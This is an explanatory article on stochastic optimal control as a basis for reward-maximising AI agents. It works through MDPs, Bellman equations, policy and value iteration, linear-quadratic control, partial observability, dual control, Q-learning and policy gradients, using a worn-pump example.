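# Stochastic optimal control as a formal basis for AI agents that maximise reward over time

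## What a stochastic optimal control problem is

Stochastic optimal control is the mathematics of choosing actions over time to maximise an expected total reward, or minimise an expected total cost, when the results of those actions depend partly on chance. Engineers and operations researchers have developed it since the 1950s for tasks such as steering aircraft, managing stocks of goods and deciding when to replace machinery. In the 1980s and 1990s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted its problem statement for reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn how to act from the rewards that follow their actions. The problem statement brought with it a definition of an agent as something that chooses actions to maximise expected reward over time. Much theory about AI agents starts from this definition, and researchers disagree about whether it is sound and whether it is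 safe to build systems that fit it.

The definition is broad because it places no condition on how the agent works internally. A refinery controller whose designers solved the equations in advance can satisfy it, and so can a program that learned backgammon by playing. It does require a single quantity to maximise, which much of ordinary control engineering does without. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, divided control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking problems, the engineer supplies a reference trajectory and the controller keeps the system close to it. In optimal control problems, the engineer supplies a measure of performance and leaves the trajectory open. Their example is a two-legged walking robot. A designer may be unable to write down the right path for each limb, yet can still specify that the robot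 should move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. The measure must then include everything the designer cares about. Sutton and colleagues also conceded that tracking had proved more tractable and gave more reliable controllers in many applications.

### The parts of the problem

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2, .... At step t the environment is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and it receives a reward r(s_t, a_t), which is a single number. Control theorists usually minimise a cost, the negative of the reward, instead. A transition function f determines the next state from the present state, the action and a random disturbance w_t, such as wind pushing against an aircraft between course corrections. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, gives the example of a stock of goods, where the next stock level is the present level plus the order (the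 action) minus the demand (the disturbance), or zero if demand exceeds the available stock.

The agent chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. The boundary between the two need not match the physical boundary of a machine. A robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will, and so does whatever computes the reward.

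A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The control problem is to find the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t).

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0, and E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possible disturbances. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ.

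The discounted sum inside the brackets is the return. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value and a reward ten steps away for about 35%. Without discounting, any two policies that earn a steady positive reward in a process that never ends have infinite totals, so the totals cannot be used to rank them. With γ below 1, a constant reward r received at every step forever adds up to a finite total, r/(1 − γ). Discounting also expresses a preference for earlier rewards, and one can read γ as the probability that the process continues from each step to the next.

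The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. When it is finite, discounting is unnecessary, and the best action generally depends on how many steps remain. For example, an investment that pays off in three steps is worthless when only two remain. When the horizon is infinite and the rewards and probabilities stay the same from step to step, the agent faces the same prospects from a given state whenever it gets there. Sutton and colleagues note that for the discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, a stationary rule is enough, meaning one that assigns actions to states regardless of the time step.

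Taking the expected value is a further choice. When outcomes are random, a policy does not determine the return, so there is no definite return to maximise. At the start of the field, Bellman (1954) wrote in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that "we must agree to measure the value of a policy" by some average. An average ignores spread, so two policies with the same expected return rank equally even if one occasionally ends in ruin. Designers who care about the difference need a risk-sensitive variant of the theory.

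Reinforcement learning researchers usually replace f and w with transition probabilities, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. This follows from the control description, because it is the probability that the disturbance w takes a value for which f(s, a, w) equals s′. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the agent observes the state at every step.

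Powell thinks the change of notation was a mistake. A modeller can compute f for one state, one action and one disturbance at a time, whereas a full table of transition probabilities needs an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, and almost nobody can fill it in for realistic problems. He points out that people who simulate an MDP on a computer end up programming f and w anyway. Powell recommends his own framework, which is closely modelled on the control theorists' one. His complaint is about how easily a model can be turned into software. It does not affect the definition of an agent, because both descriptions assign the same expected return to every policy.

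### A pump that wears out

Bellman listed machine replacement among the applications, and a single pump can illustrate every part of the problem. At each step the pump is either working or worn. A working pump earns a reward of 10 and then becomes worn with probability 0.2. The operator can run a worn pump for a reward of 4, in which case it stays worn, or repair it for a reward of −5, after which it works again. The discount factor is 0.9.

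| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run | 10 | Working (probability 0.8) or worn (0.2) |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −5 | Working |

In the control theorists' form, the disturbance w could be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and f would turn a working pump into a worn one whenever w is below 0.2.

Consider the policy of never repairing. Its value function, written V, is the expected return from each state when the operator follows it. From the worn state the pump earns 4 at every step for ever, so

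V(worn) = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

For the working state, the return splits into the reward now and the discounted return from the next step onwards. The next step finds the pump working with probability 0.8 and worn with probability 0.2, which gives

V(working) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(working) + 0.2 × 40] = 17.2 + 0.72 × V(working).

Solving for V(working) gives 17.2/0.28, or about 61.4. This is an average over histories with very different returns. A pump that wears in its first step returns 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, while one that never wore would return 100.

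The values also depend heavily on the discount factor γ. Under the same policy, a working pump is worth 2.25 times as much as a worn one when γ is 0.5, about 1.5 times as much when γ is 0.9, and only 1.07 times as much when γ is 0.99, because at high γ most of the sum comes from the many steps after the pump has become worn. The discount factor can also change which action is best. With γ = 0 only the present step counts, so an operator would never pay 5 for a repair when the worn pump could earn 4. The designer's goal is therefore specified by γ as well as the reward. The next section covers the solution methods that determine whether repair is worthwhile at γ = 0.9.

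### Why the answer is a policy and not a list of actions

In a deterministic problem, where nothing is random, the starting state and the list of actions fix every later state. The operator can therefore write out every action in advance, and watching the system as it runs gives no new information. In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2019) accordingly writes the total cost of a deterministic problem as a function of the starting state and the sequence of controls.

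Randomness breaks this link. Suppose the pump starts out working and the operator wants to decide now what to do at the third step. By then the pump has had two chances to wear, so it still works with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and has worn with probability 0.36. If the operator schedules a repair for that step, there is a 64% chance that the pump won't need it. If the operator schedules no repair, there is a 36% chance that the pump will be worn and go unrepaired at that step. The rule "repair if worn" avoids both errors because the operator sees the pump's state before choosing the action. Control engineers call such a rule feedback, meaning that the action depends on the state that actually occurs. In Powell's formal version, noise in the transition function means that each control has to be a function of the information available at time t, and the problem becomes finding that function.

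Bellman came to policies through a different problem, the size of the calculation. In his 1954 paper he first defines a policy as a sequence of decisions, then argues that one can carry out a long process without knowing the whole sequence. A rule that gives the present decision in terms of the present state is enough. Bellman (1956), in *Dynamic Programming*, gives the example of a process with two decisions at each of ten stages. Finding the whole sequence at once is a problem in twenty variables, while finding the best decisions at each stage in terms of the current situation is a problem in two variables. For stochastic processes, he considers enumerating sequences "virtually impossible".

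Not every random problem needs feedback, though. One of Bellman's own examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate machine. Each use of the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left in the chosen mine or wrecks the machine for good, with a different chance of success in each mine. The best policy is a simple rule on the amounts of gold remaining: send the machine where the immediate expected gain is larger relative to the immediate expected loss. But here an operator could write the choices down beforehand and lose nothing, since as long as the machine survives the remaining gold follows from the choices already made. Feedback is worth something only when observation can reveal a state that the operator could not have worked out. (Bellman also warned that the ratio rule fails in more complicated processes, citing a counterexample by Samuel Karlin and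 Harold Shapiro.)

A rule based on the present state is enough only if the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. This is the Markov assumption: given the present state and action, the probabilities of the next state and reward do not depend on anything earlier. The pump example makes this assumption, so a working pump has a 20% chance of wearing at every step, however long it has run. Real pumps may well wear more readily with age, and the modeller can account for this by adding age to the state. "Working, three years old" and "working, ten years old" are then different states with different chances of wear. If cold weather causes wear and cold spells last for days, the state must include the weather too. The assumption therefore constrains the modeller's choice of state more than the world itself. Powell builds it into his definition of a state as the information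 from the history that is necessary and sufficient to compute rewards, constraints and transitions.

Adding variables to the state multiplies the number of possible states. Ten pumps, each either working or worn, have 1,024 joint states, and thirty have more than a billion. The agent may also be unable to observe the state directly, for instance when wear is invisible from outside and the operator has only a noisy gauge. The problem is then a partially observable MDP, which needs additional mathematical tools.

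### How control theory met artificial intelligence

Bellman worked out the theory in the early 1950s, partly at the RAND Corporation. In *Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1957) explains that he coined the title phrase for the mathematical theory of multi-stage decision processes. Ronald Howard devised policy iteration, a second way of solving MDPs, to plan the mailing of Sears catalogues, and published it in 1960. Around the same time, Rudolf Kalman developed the theory of linear systems with quadratic costs, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, and the penalty grows with the square of each deviation. One of Bertsekas's examples is a problem of this kind, in which a material passes through a series of ovens and the aim is to bring its final temperature close to a target while using little energy. If nothing limits the controls, the best policy in such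 problems is also linear in the state, which made the theory usable on the computers of the day.

Reinforcement learning grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the idea that an animal repeats what has brought satisfaction. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton revived the idea for computing around 1980. In 1983, with Charles Anderson, they described a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, guided only by a signal at each failure. Researchers were slow to connect this work with control, probably because dynamic programming looked like an offline calculation that needs an accurate model and works backwards from the end, while a learner has no model and has to work forwards. In his 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis, Christopher Watkins treated learning from reward as solving an MDP. Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1990), in *Learning and Sequential Decision Making*, compared animal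 learning with engineers' theories of adaptive control. A year later, at the American Control Conference in Boston, Sutton and colleagues argued to control engineers that reinforcement learning could solve optimal control problems with unknown dynamics while using little computation. According to Bertsekas, two textbooks then shaped the field: one that he and John Tsitsiklis wrote in 1996 from the perspective of control and optimisation, and one that Sutton and Barto wrote in 1998 from the perspective of AI.

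The two fields kept their separate vocabularies. The table, which largely follows Bertsekas's list of equivalents, matches the main terms and symbols.

| Control theory | Reinforcement learning | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, decision maker | Agent | Whatever decides between running and repairing |
| System, plant | Environment | The pump |
| State, x | State, s | Working or worn |
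| Control, u | Action, a | Run or repair |
| Cost per stage, g | Reward, r (opposite sign) | 10, 4 or −5 as rewards |
| Control law | Policy, π | For instance, "never repair" |
| Cost-to-go, J | Value function, V (opposite sign) | 61.4 and 40 under that policy |
| Discount factor, α | Discount factor, γ | 0.9 |
| System identification | Learning a model | Estimating the 0.2 chance of wear |

"Planning" and "learning" also have narrow meanings in reinforcement learning. Bertsekas describes planning as solving the problem with a known mathematical model, and learning as mainly solving it without an explicit one. An operator who knows the three rows of the pump's own table can plan in this sense.

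## How an optimal policy is found when the system is known

Under the policy of never repairing, a working pump has a value of 61.4 and a worn one has a value of 40. An operator could evaluate both policies to see whether repair does better, since the pump offers a choice in only one state. This approach is impractical for larger systems, because 100 states with two actions in each give 2^100 stationary policies, or about 10^30. Dynamic programming avoids evaluating every policy by calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

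### The Bellman optimality equation

The method rests on the principle of optimality: from any point in an optimal plan, the rest of the plan is optimal for the problem that starts there. Bertsekas illustrates it with a road trip. If the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston passes through Chicago, its second leg must be the fastest route from Chicago to Boston. Otherwise the driver could shorten the whole trip by swapping in a faster leg, since the choices made before Chicago don't restrict the choices after it. In a random problem, the same argument applies to every state the system might reach. If a policy is suboptimal from one of these states onwards, replacing that part with a better one raises the expected return of the whole policy.

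The argument depends on the objective being an expected sum. Suppose the operator instead wanted the best chance of earning at least 50 in total. The right choice for a worn pump would then depend on how much it had already earned, which the state "worn" doesn't record. The principle would hold again only if the modeller added the running total to the state.

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. By the principle of optimality, the agent achieves it by choosing the best action now and acting optimally afterwards, so

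V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This is the Bellman optimality equation. The calculation for the never-repair policy split the return in the same way, but with the action fixed in advance. For the pump at γ = 0.9, the equation becomes

V*(working) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V*(working) + 0.2 × V*(worn)]

V*(worn) = the larger of 4 + 0.9 × V*(worn) and −5 + 0.9 × V*(working).

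There is one equation and one unknown for each state. Once the agent has V*, it only needs to look one step ahead, because V* already accounts for everything that comes later. In each state, it takes an action that attains the maximum in that state's equation.

With a finite horizon, the equations can be solved in a single pass backwards from the end, since the values with k steps remaining depend only on the values with k − 1 remaining. Buchli, Farshidian and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots*, point out that the computation then grows linearly with the number of steps, whereas it grows exponentially if the whole sequence is optimised at once. On a small problem, working backwards may not save any computation. In their example, a graph with ten routes from start to goal, searching forwards takes 28 units of computation and searching backwards takes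 30. But the backward search also gives the cost of reaching the goal from every node, so a traveller who ends up at the wrong node can carry on from there, whereas the forward search would have to start again. This matters a great deal in stochastic problems, where random disturbances constantly push the system off its planned path.

### Policy iteration

With an infinite horizon there is no last step to start from, and V* appears on both sides of the equation. Howard's policy iteration therefore alternates between evaluating the current policy, which requires solving only linear equations, and switching each state to the action that looks best given those values.

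Start with never repairing. If the operator repairs a worn pump once and never again, the expected return from the worn state is −5 + 0.9 × 61.4 = 50.3, compared with 40 for leaving it alone. Repairing is therefore an improvement, and if it is worth doing once it is worth doing every time the pump wears. Evaluating the new policy gives

V(working) = 77.1 and V(worn) = 64.4.

The algorithm then checks for further improvements. Running the worn pump for one more step before repairing it would return 4 + 0.9 × 64.4 = 62.0, which is less than 64.4. No action changes, so the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and "repair if worn" is optimal. In general, each round before the last produces a policy that is at least as good in every state and strictly better in at least one. There are finitely many policies, so the process must stop.

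Policy iteration could still take a very long time. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) summarise the known result that, for any fixed discount factor γ, a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions bounds the number of arithmetic operations. The bound gets worse as γ approaches 1, and it gives no guarantee if γ may vary from one problem to the next. Zhong and Ye then construct problems with no randomness and at most two actions per state in which policy iteration passes through exponentially many policies, in the order of a binary counter, before it reaches the best one. The discount factors in these problems differ from 1 by less than 1/4^N, where N is the number of states.

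This happens because policy iteration changes the actions in all the states at once, each on the basis of values that the other changes are about to make obsolete. On deterministic discounted problems, a rule that switches the action only in the state where this is most profitable, and then re-evaluates, needs only polynomially many steps. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) cites a proof that, for MDPs in general, policy iteration can take more than polynomial time even after a little random noise is added to the numbers. These are all worst-case results, so policy iteration can still finish in a few rounds on a typical problem, as it does on the pump.

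### Value iteration and what discounting does

Value iteration skips the evaluation of policies. It starts with any guess for the values, usually zero everywhere, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and takes the result as the next guess. One pass over all the states is a sweep. For the pump at γ = 0.9, the sweeps give these values:

| Sweeps | V(working) | V(worn) | Better action when worn |
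|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Run |
| 2 | 17.9 | 7.6 | Run |
| 3 | 24.3 | 11.1 | Repair |
| 4 | 29.5 | 16.8 | Repair |
| 50 | 76.7 | 64.0 | Repair |
| Limit | 77.1 | 64.4 | Repair |

If the values start at zero, then after k sweeps they are the best expected returns with k steps remaining. The table therefore also solves the finite-horizon problem, where the best policy is to repair a worn pump if at least three steps remain and otherwise to run it. The best action stays the same from the third sweep on, although the values take much longer to settle.

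Discounting makes the values converge. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, the results they give for each action differ by at most γd, because the next state's value enters the right-hand side only as an average multiplied by γ. Taking the maximum over actions can't widen this gap. Each sweep therefore reduces the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, a property called contraction. A sweep leaves V* unchanged, so every other guess moves towards it. V* is also the only solution, because a sweep would bring any two solutions closer together, yet it must leave both unchanged.

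Fifty sweeps at γ = 0.9 cut the maximum error to about half a per cent of its starting value. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 524 sweeps to guarantee the same reduction. At γ = 1 the argument fails, and the pump's values would keep rising by about 7.5 per sweep, which is the average reward per step under the repair policy. Undiscounted problems need other conditions, such as a final state that the process is certain to reach, or another criterion, such as the average reward per step.

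Repair is worthwhile only when γ is above 15/22, or about 0.68. At γ = 0.5, for example, never repairing makes a worn pump worth 8 and a working one worth 18. A single repair would return −5 + 0.5 × 18 = 4, which is less than 8, so the operator should leave the pump worn. Because γ is part of the objective, a designer who lowers it to speed up the calculation may end up solving a different problem.

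### Continuous time

Many physical systems, such as aircraft, change continuously. Engineers describe them by a drift f(x, u), the rate at which the state x moves under control u, together with noise that adds variance σ² per unit of time. Costs accumulate at a rate L(x, u), and a discount rate β replaces the discount factor γ, with γ = e^(−β) over one unit of time. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 0.105.

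To get the continuous form of the Bellman equation, apply the discrete one to a very short interval, expand the value at the end of the interval around the present state, and let the interval shrink to zero. Buchli and colleagues carry this out in detail. For a single state variable and an infinite horizon, with J(x) as the lowest expected cost from x, the result is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

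βJ(x) = min over u of [ L(x, u) + J′(x) f(x, u) + ½σ² J″(x) ].

- βJ(x), on the left, comes from discounting. It plays the part of interest on the future cost.
- L(x, u) is the cost incurred now.
- J′(x) f(x, u) is the rate at which the control moves the system towards more or less costly states. J′ is the slope of the cost function and f is the speed of travel along it.
- ½σ² J″(x) is the effect of noise. Where J curves upwards, a random push in one direction costs more than an equal push in the other direction saves, so noise raises the expected cost.

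The second derivative appears because of how noise accumulates. Over a short time δt, the drift moves the state by an amount proportional to δt, whose square is negligible. Noise moves the state by a typical distance proportional to the square root of δt, so the square of that distance is proportional to δt. This is the same order as the other terms, so it remains as δt shrinks. With a finite horizon, J also depends on time, which adds −∂J/∂t to the left-hand side.

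The unknown in the equation is a function instead of a finite list of values, and most such equations cannot be solved in closed form. The main exception is the linear-quadratic problem.

### The linear-quadratic case

Suppose a state x should stay close to zero, the control u shifts it directly, and a random disturbance w with mean zero and variance σ² is added at each step:

x′ = x + u + w, with cost x² + u² per step.

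Here x′ is the next state and nothing is discounted. Leave out the noise for now and guess that the lowest total cost from x has the form Px² for some number P. The Bellman equation is then

Px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P(x + u)² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −[P/(1 + P)] x. Substituting this back and cancelling x² leaves P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1. The positive solution is P = 1.618, the golden ratio. The multiplier P/(1 + P), known as the gain, is 0.618. The best controller therefore removes 61.8% of the deviation at each step. Removing all of it would cost too much in u², and removing less would leave too much in x². (With γ = 0.9 the gain would be 0.588, since future deviations would count for less.)

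The equation for P is the simplest example of a Riccati equation. With many state variables P becomes a matrix, but the steps are the same. McCausland (1972), in *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers*, solved this scalar problem for a finite number of steps and found that the gains are ratios of Fibonacci numbers. If the final state is left free, the gain is 0 with one step to go, 1/2 with two, 3/5 with three and 8/13 (already about 0.615) with four.

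With the noise put back, the expected value of P(x + u + w)² is P(x + u)² + Pσ², because w has mean zero and is independent of the state and control. The extra term doesn't contain u, so the best control is the same as before. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, meaning that the optimal controller for the noisy system is the one that would be optimal if every disturbance took its mean value. Noise adds an average of 1.618σ² to the cost per step, which the controller can't reduce any further. The continuous version, with drift u and cost rate x² + u², gives J = x² plus a constant rate of cost from noise, and a control of u = −x. J″ is constant, so the noise term again doesn't affect the choice of control.

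Certainty equivalence needs linear dynamics, quadratic costs, additive noise and no limits on the control. If a deviation above 10 would destroy the machine, the cost is no longer quadratic, and the controller should keep further from 10 when the disturbances are larger. Certainty equivalence also fails when the effect of the control is random. If the control u shifts the state by bu, where b is drawn afresh at each step with mean 1 and variance 1, stronger action adds more variance. The same calculation then gives P = 2.414 and a gain of only 0.414, although the average effect of the control has not changed. Even where certainty equivalence holds, it covers only disturbances that the model includes, and optimal controllers can be fragile when the model is wrong.

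### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has observed the state at every step. Suppose instead that wear is invisible, the pump's earnings appear only in the annual accounts, and the operator has a gauge that reads "worn" or "working" and is right 80% of the time. One reading isn't enough to identify the state, and the history of readings and actions grows without limit. The operator can replace this history with a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far.

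Suppose the operator believes there is a 0.3 chance that the pump is worn, and the gauge reads "worn". The pump is worn and the gauge right with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. It is working and the gauge wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Bayes' rule, which divides the first number by the total, gives

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63.

A reading of "working" would have lowered the belief to about 0.10. If the operator runs the pump for another step, the belief rises from 0.63 to 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.2 ≈ 0.71 before the next reading, because a working pump may wear during that step.

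The belief has the Markov property because the current belief, the action and the next reading determine the next belief without any older readings. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies to it unchanged. This MDP is difficult to solve because it has infinitely many states, even when the number of hidden states is finite. With two hidden states, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and with n hidden states it consists of n − 1 such numbers.

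For linear systems with normally distributed noise, the belief is itself a normal distribution, so a mean and a variance (or, with several variables, a covariance matrix) describe it completely. The Kalman filter computes them. It predicts the next state from the model, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the actual and expected readings. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the filter's formulas closely resemble the solution of the linear-quadratic control problem. In the scalar example above, if the sensor noise has the same variance as the disturbance, the long-run correction is 0.618 of the difference, which equals the control gain. With quadratic costs, the optimal controller applies the ordinary gain to the filter's estimate as if it were the true state. This works because the controls don't affect the accuracy of the estimate, so there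 is no benefit in choosing them to learn more about the state.

### Dual control

In most problems with hidden quantities, some actions reveal more than others. Suppose the pump's operator holds the belief of 0.63 and will see the true state from the next step onwards, and that repairing a working pump costs 5 and leaves it working. Running the pump is then worth 67.5 and repairing it is worth 64.4, so the operator should run it. An immediate inspection would raise the expected return to 69.1, since the operator could then repair the pump if it was worn and run it otherwise. The operator should therefore be willing to pay up to about 1.5 for an inspection, even though it does nothing to the pump itself.

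In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), Feldbaum introduced the idea that a control has two effects when the system is partly unknown. It moves the state and changes what the controller will know later. Reinforcement learning researchers now call the conflict between these effects the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Feldbaum extended the theory to systems whose properties drift over time. In *On optimal control of Markov processes* (1962), he found that the optimal controller in a simple case accumulates new information while old information loses its value.

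*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) gives an example that shows how the main approaches differ. The state follows x′ = x + bu + noise, as in the linear-quadratic problem, but the controller doesn't know the fixed number b. The controller starts with an estimate of b and a variance that measures its uncertainty, and it improves the estimate each time it observes the response to a control.

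Suppose the estimate is 1, the uncertainty 8 and the noise variance 1. The state is at x = 1, and the controller minimises the next x² plus the present u². A certainty-equivalent controller treats the estimate as exact and chooses u = −0.5. A cautious controller takes the uncertainty into account and chooses u = −0.1. Apart from the noise, which affects both equally, the expected cost is 2.5 for the first choice and 0.9 for the second. The cautious choice is therefore better if there is only one step. But observing the response to u = −0.5 would cut the uncertainty from 8 to 2.7, while observing the response to u = −0.1 would cut it only to 7.4. As the uncertainty grows, the cautious control shrinks towards zero, and the controller barely acts or learns, however far the state is from its target. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

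The certainty-equivalent controller learns more here, but only as a by-product of an action that is too strong given its uncertainty about b. A dual controller weighs the extra cost of a strong action now against the reduction in later costs that better knowledge will bring. If we treat b as a hidden part of the state and write the Bellman equation for beliefs about this enlarged state, the value of the next belief includes the value of information, so the controller needs no separate bonus for exploring. Klenske and Hennig estimated the expected cost of the first of two actions by sampling and found that the best choices lay on either side of zero, so a deliberate push in either direction was better than doing nothing.

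They used sampling because even this problem has no closed-form solution when there are two steps. The best second action is a complicated ratio of polynomials in the first action and the unknown b, and no formula exists for its expected cost. In 2015 they knew of no successful solutions for longer horizons with continuous states. According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Feldbaum ended his 1963 paper on the subject by naming approximate methods as the most important problem for the immediate future.

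*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) solves one variant of Feldbaum's problem exactly, deriving an explicit optimal controller for linear systems with a single control input. The controller adds a random component to its actions while data are scarce, and becomes certainty-equivalent once it has enough data. It guards against the worst disturbances and parameters rather than minimising an expected cost, so the result leaves Feldbaum's original problem open.

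### The curse of dimensionality

Even with a known model and a visible state, exact solution soon becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows. Suppose several pumps share one repair crew, which can repair one pump per step. Repairing one pump then means leaving another worn, so the operator can't solve each pump separately and must compute a value for every joint state of the pumps. For thirty pumps, one sweep of value iteration involves about 2.3 × 10^15 possible combinations of state, action and next state, which would take 26 days on a computer that handled a billion per second. Each further pump slightly more than triples the work, and with forty pumps a single sweep would take about 5,500 years.

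Continuous variables increase the number of states even faster. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, the position and speed of each joint. A grid with 100 points for each variable has 10^24 states, and halving the spacing multiplies that by about 4,000. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about six more pumps, or one or two more variables in the grid.

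Hidden states make the problem worse. If the controller cannot observe the wear on the thirty pumps, a general belief about their joint state consists of about a billion probabilities. Solving the Bellman equation then means finding a value at every point of a space with about that many dimensions.

Some problems have special structure that makes them practical to solve exactly even with many variables. In the linear-quadratic case, the value function for thirty variables is defined by a symmetric matrix with 465 distinct entries, which a computer finds almost instantly. Engineers apply this to nonlinear systems by simulating a trajectory, fitting a linear-quadratic problem around it, solving that problem, and repeating with the improved trajectory. Buchli and colleagues describe such a method for robots and note that it finds only a local optimum, meaning a controller that small changes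 cannot improve. A more general method keeps the one-step lookahead but replaces the exact value function with an approximation. Bertsekas treats constructing such approximations as a central concern of reinforcement learning.

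## How reinforcement learning solves the problem without a model

Dynamic programming requires the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. The owner of a new kind of pump has no record of how fast it wears, and no engineer can write down the probabilities for a robot walking over rubble. In control engineering, adaptive control means controlling a system while learning how it responds. Sutton and colleagues divided adaptive methods into indirect and direct methods. An indirect method estimates a model from data and calculates a policy from that model. The pump's owner would count how often working pumps wear out, estimate the probability at about 0.2, and run policy iteration. A direct method uses each experience to adjust the policy, or the values that determine it, without estimating that probability.

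When Sutton and colleagues were writing, most adaptive methods for MDPs were indirect, meaning that they estimated a model and calculated a controller from it. They argued that the choice between direct and indirect methods matters little in linear regulation and tracking, where the controller is easy to calculate. In nonlinear optimal control the calculation is very demanding, and an indirect method has to repeat it whenever the estimates change. Sutton and colleagues therefore favoured direct methods such as reinforcement learning. Quer and Ribera Borrell (2023), in *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reinforcement learning is also meant for problems too large for exact methods.

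### Q-learning

A direct method can't rely on the value function V alone, because choosing an action from V means looking one step ahead, and that takes the transition probabilities. Watkins worked instead with Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in a state is simply the one with the largest Q. The Bellman equation for Q is

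Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Q-learning replaces the sum over all possible next states with the one next state that actually occurs. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the step size η is a number between 0 and 1. All other entries stay as they were.

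Suppose the current estimate for repairing a worn pump is 50. The operator repairs it, receives −5, and now has a working pump whose estimated value is 70. With γ = 0.9, this experience suggests a value of −5 + 0.9 × 70 = 58, which is 8 more than the old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 50 + 0.1 × 8 = 50.8. The correct value is 64.4. The estimate of 70 for the working pump is also too low, and both estimates will rise together as the operator gains experience.

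The method does not need to know the transition probabilities because the environment already produces next states at the right frequencies. Once the estimates are correct, running a working pump gives an update target of 79.4 if the pump survives the step and 68.0 if it wears. The pump survives 80% of the time, so the targets average 77.1, the same value the Bellman equation gives.

Watkins proved that the estimates converge to the true Q with probability one, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Usually, this means that the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n at the nth update of an entry meets both conditions. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as necessary from a bad starting guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the random fluctuations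 die out. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the estimate for a working pump would keep fluctuating around 77.1.

Sutton and colleagues regard the need to keep trying every action as a weak condition, because any algorithm that can solve the problem must meet it. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the operator always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the operator first runs a worn pump, the estimate for running rises to 0.4 while the estimate for repairing stays at 0. The operator then never repairs, and the estimate for running climbs towards 40, the value of the never-repair policy. The usual remedy is to choose the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally. Q-learning still converges to the optimal values under this rule, because its update uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it. Unlike a dual controller, an agent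 that explores at random does not consider how much it would learn from each trial.

Direct and indirect methods can be combined. Sutton's 1990 Dyna design uses each real experience both to update Q and to improve a model, then applies the same Q-learning update to experiences that the model generates. Direct methods are still subject to the curse of dimensionality. For thirty pumps that share one repair crew, a table of Q needs about 17 billion entries, and the agent must visit each many times.

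### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy itself. The policy π_θ has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and gives a probability for each action. Let τ stand for a whole history of states and actions, R(τ) for its return, and p_θ(τ) for its probability under the policy. The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all histories. To improve the policy, the agent needs the gradient ∇J, which gives the direction in which a small change in θ raises the expected return fastest. Because ∇p = p ∇log p,

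∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) ].

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, credits this step, the likelihood-ratio trick, to a 1992 paper by Williams. It turns the gradient into an expected value, which the agent can estimate by averaging over histories that it has lived through. The probability of a history is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which don't. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of the transition terms is zero. This leaves

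∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

with a sum over time steps. The agent raises the probability of the actions it took in proportion to the return that followed, and never needs to know how the environment works. The derivation doesn't use the Markov assumption either, so the policy may take the whole history of observations as its input.

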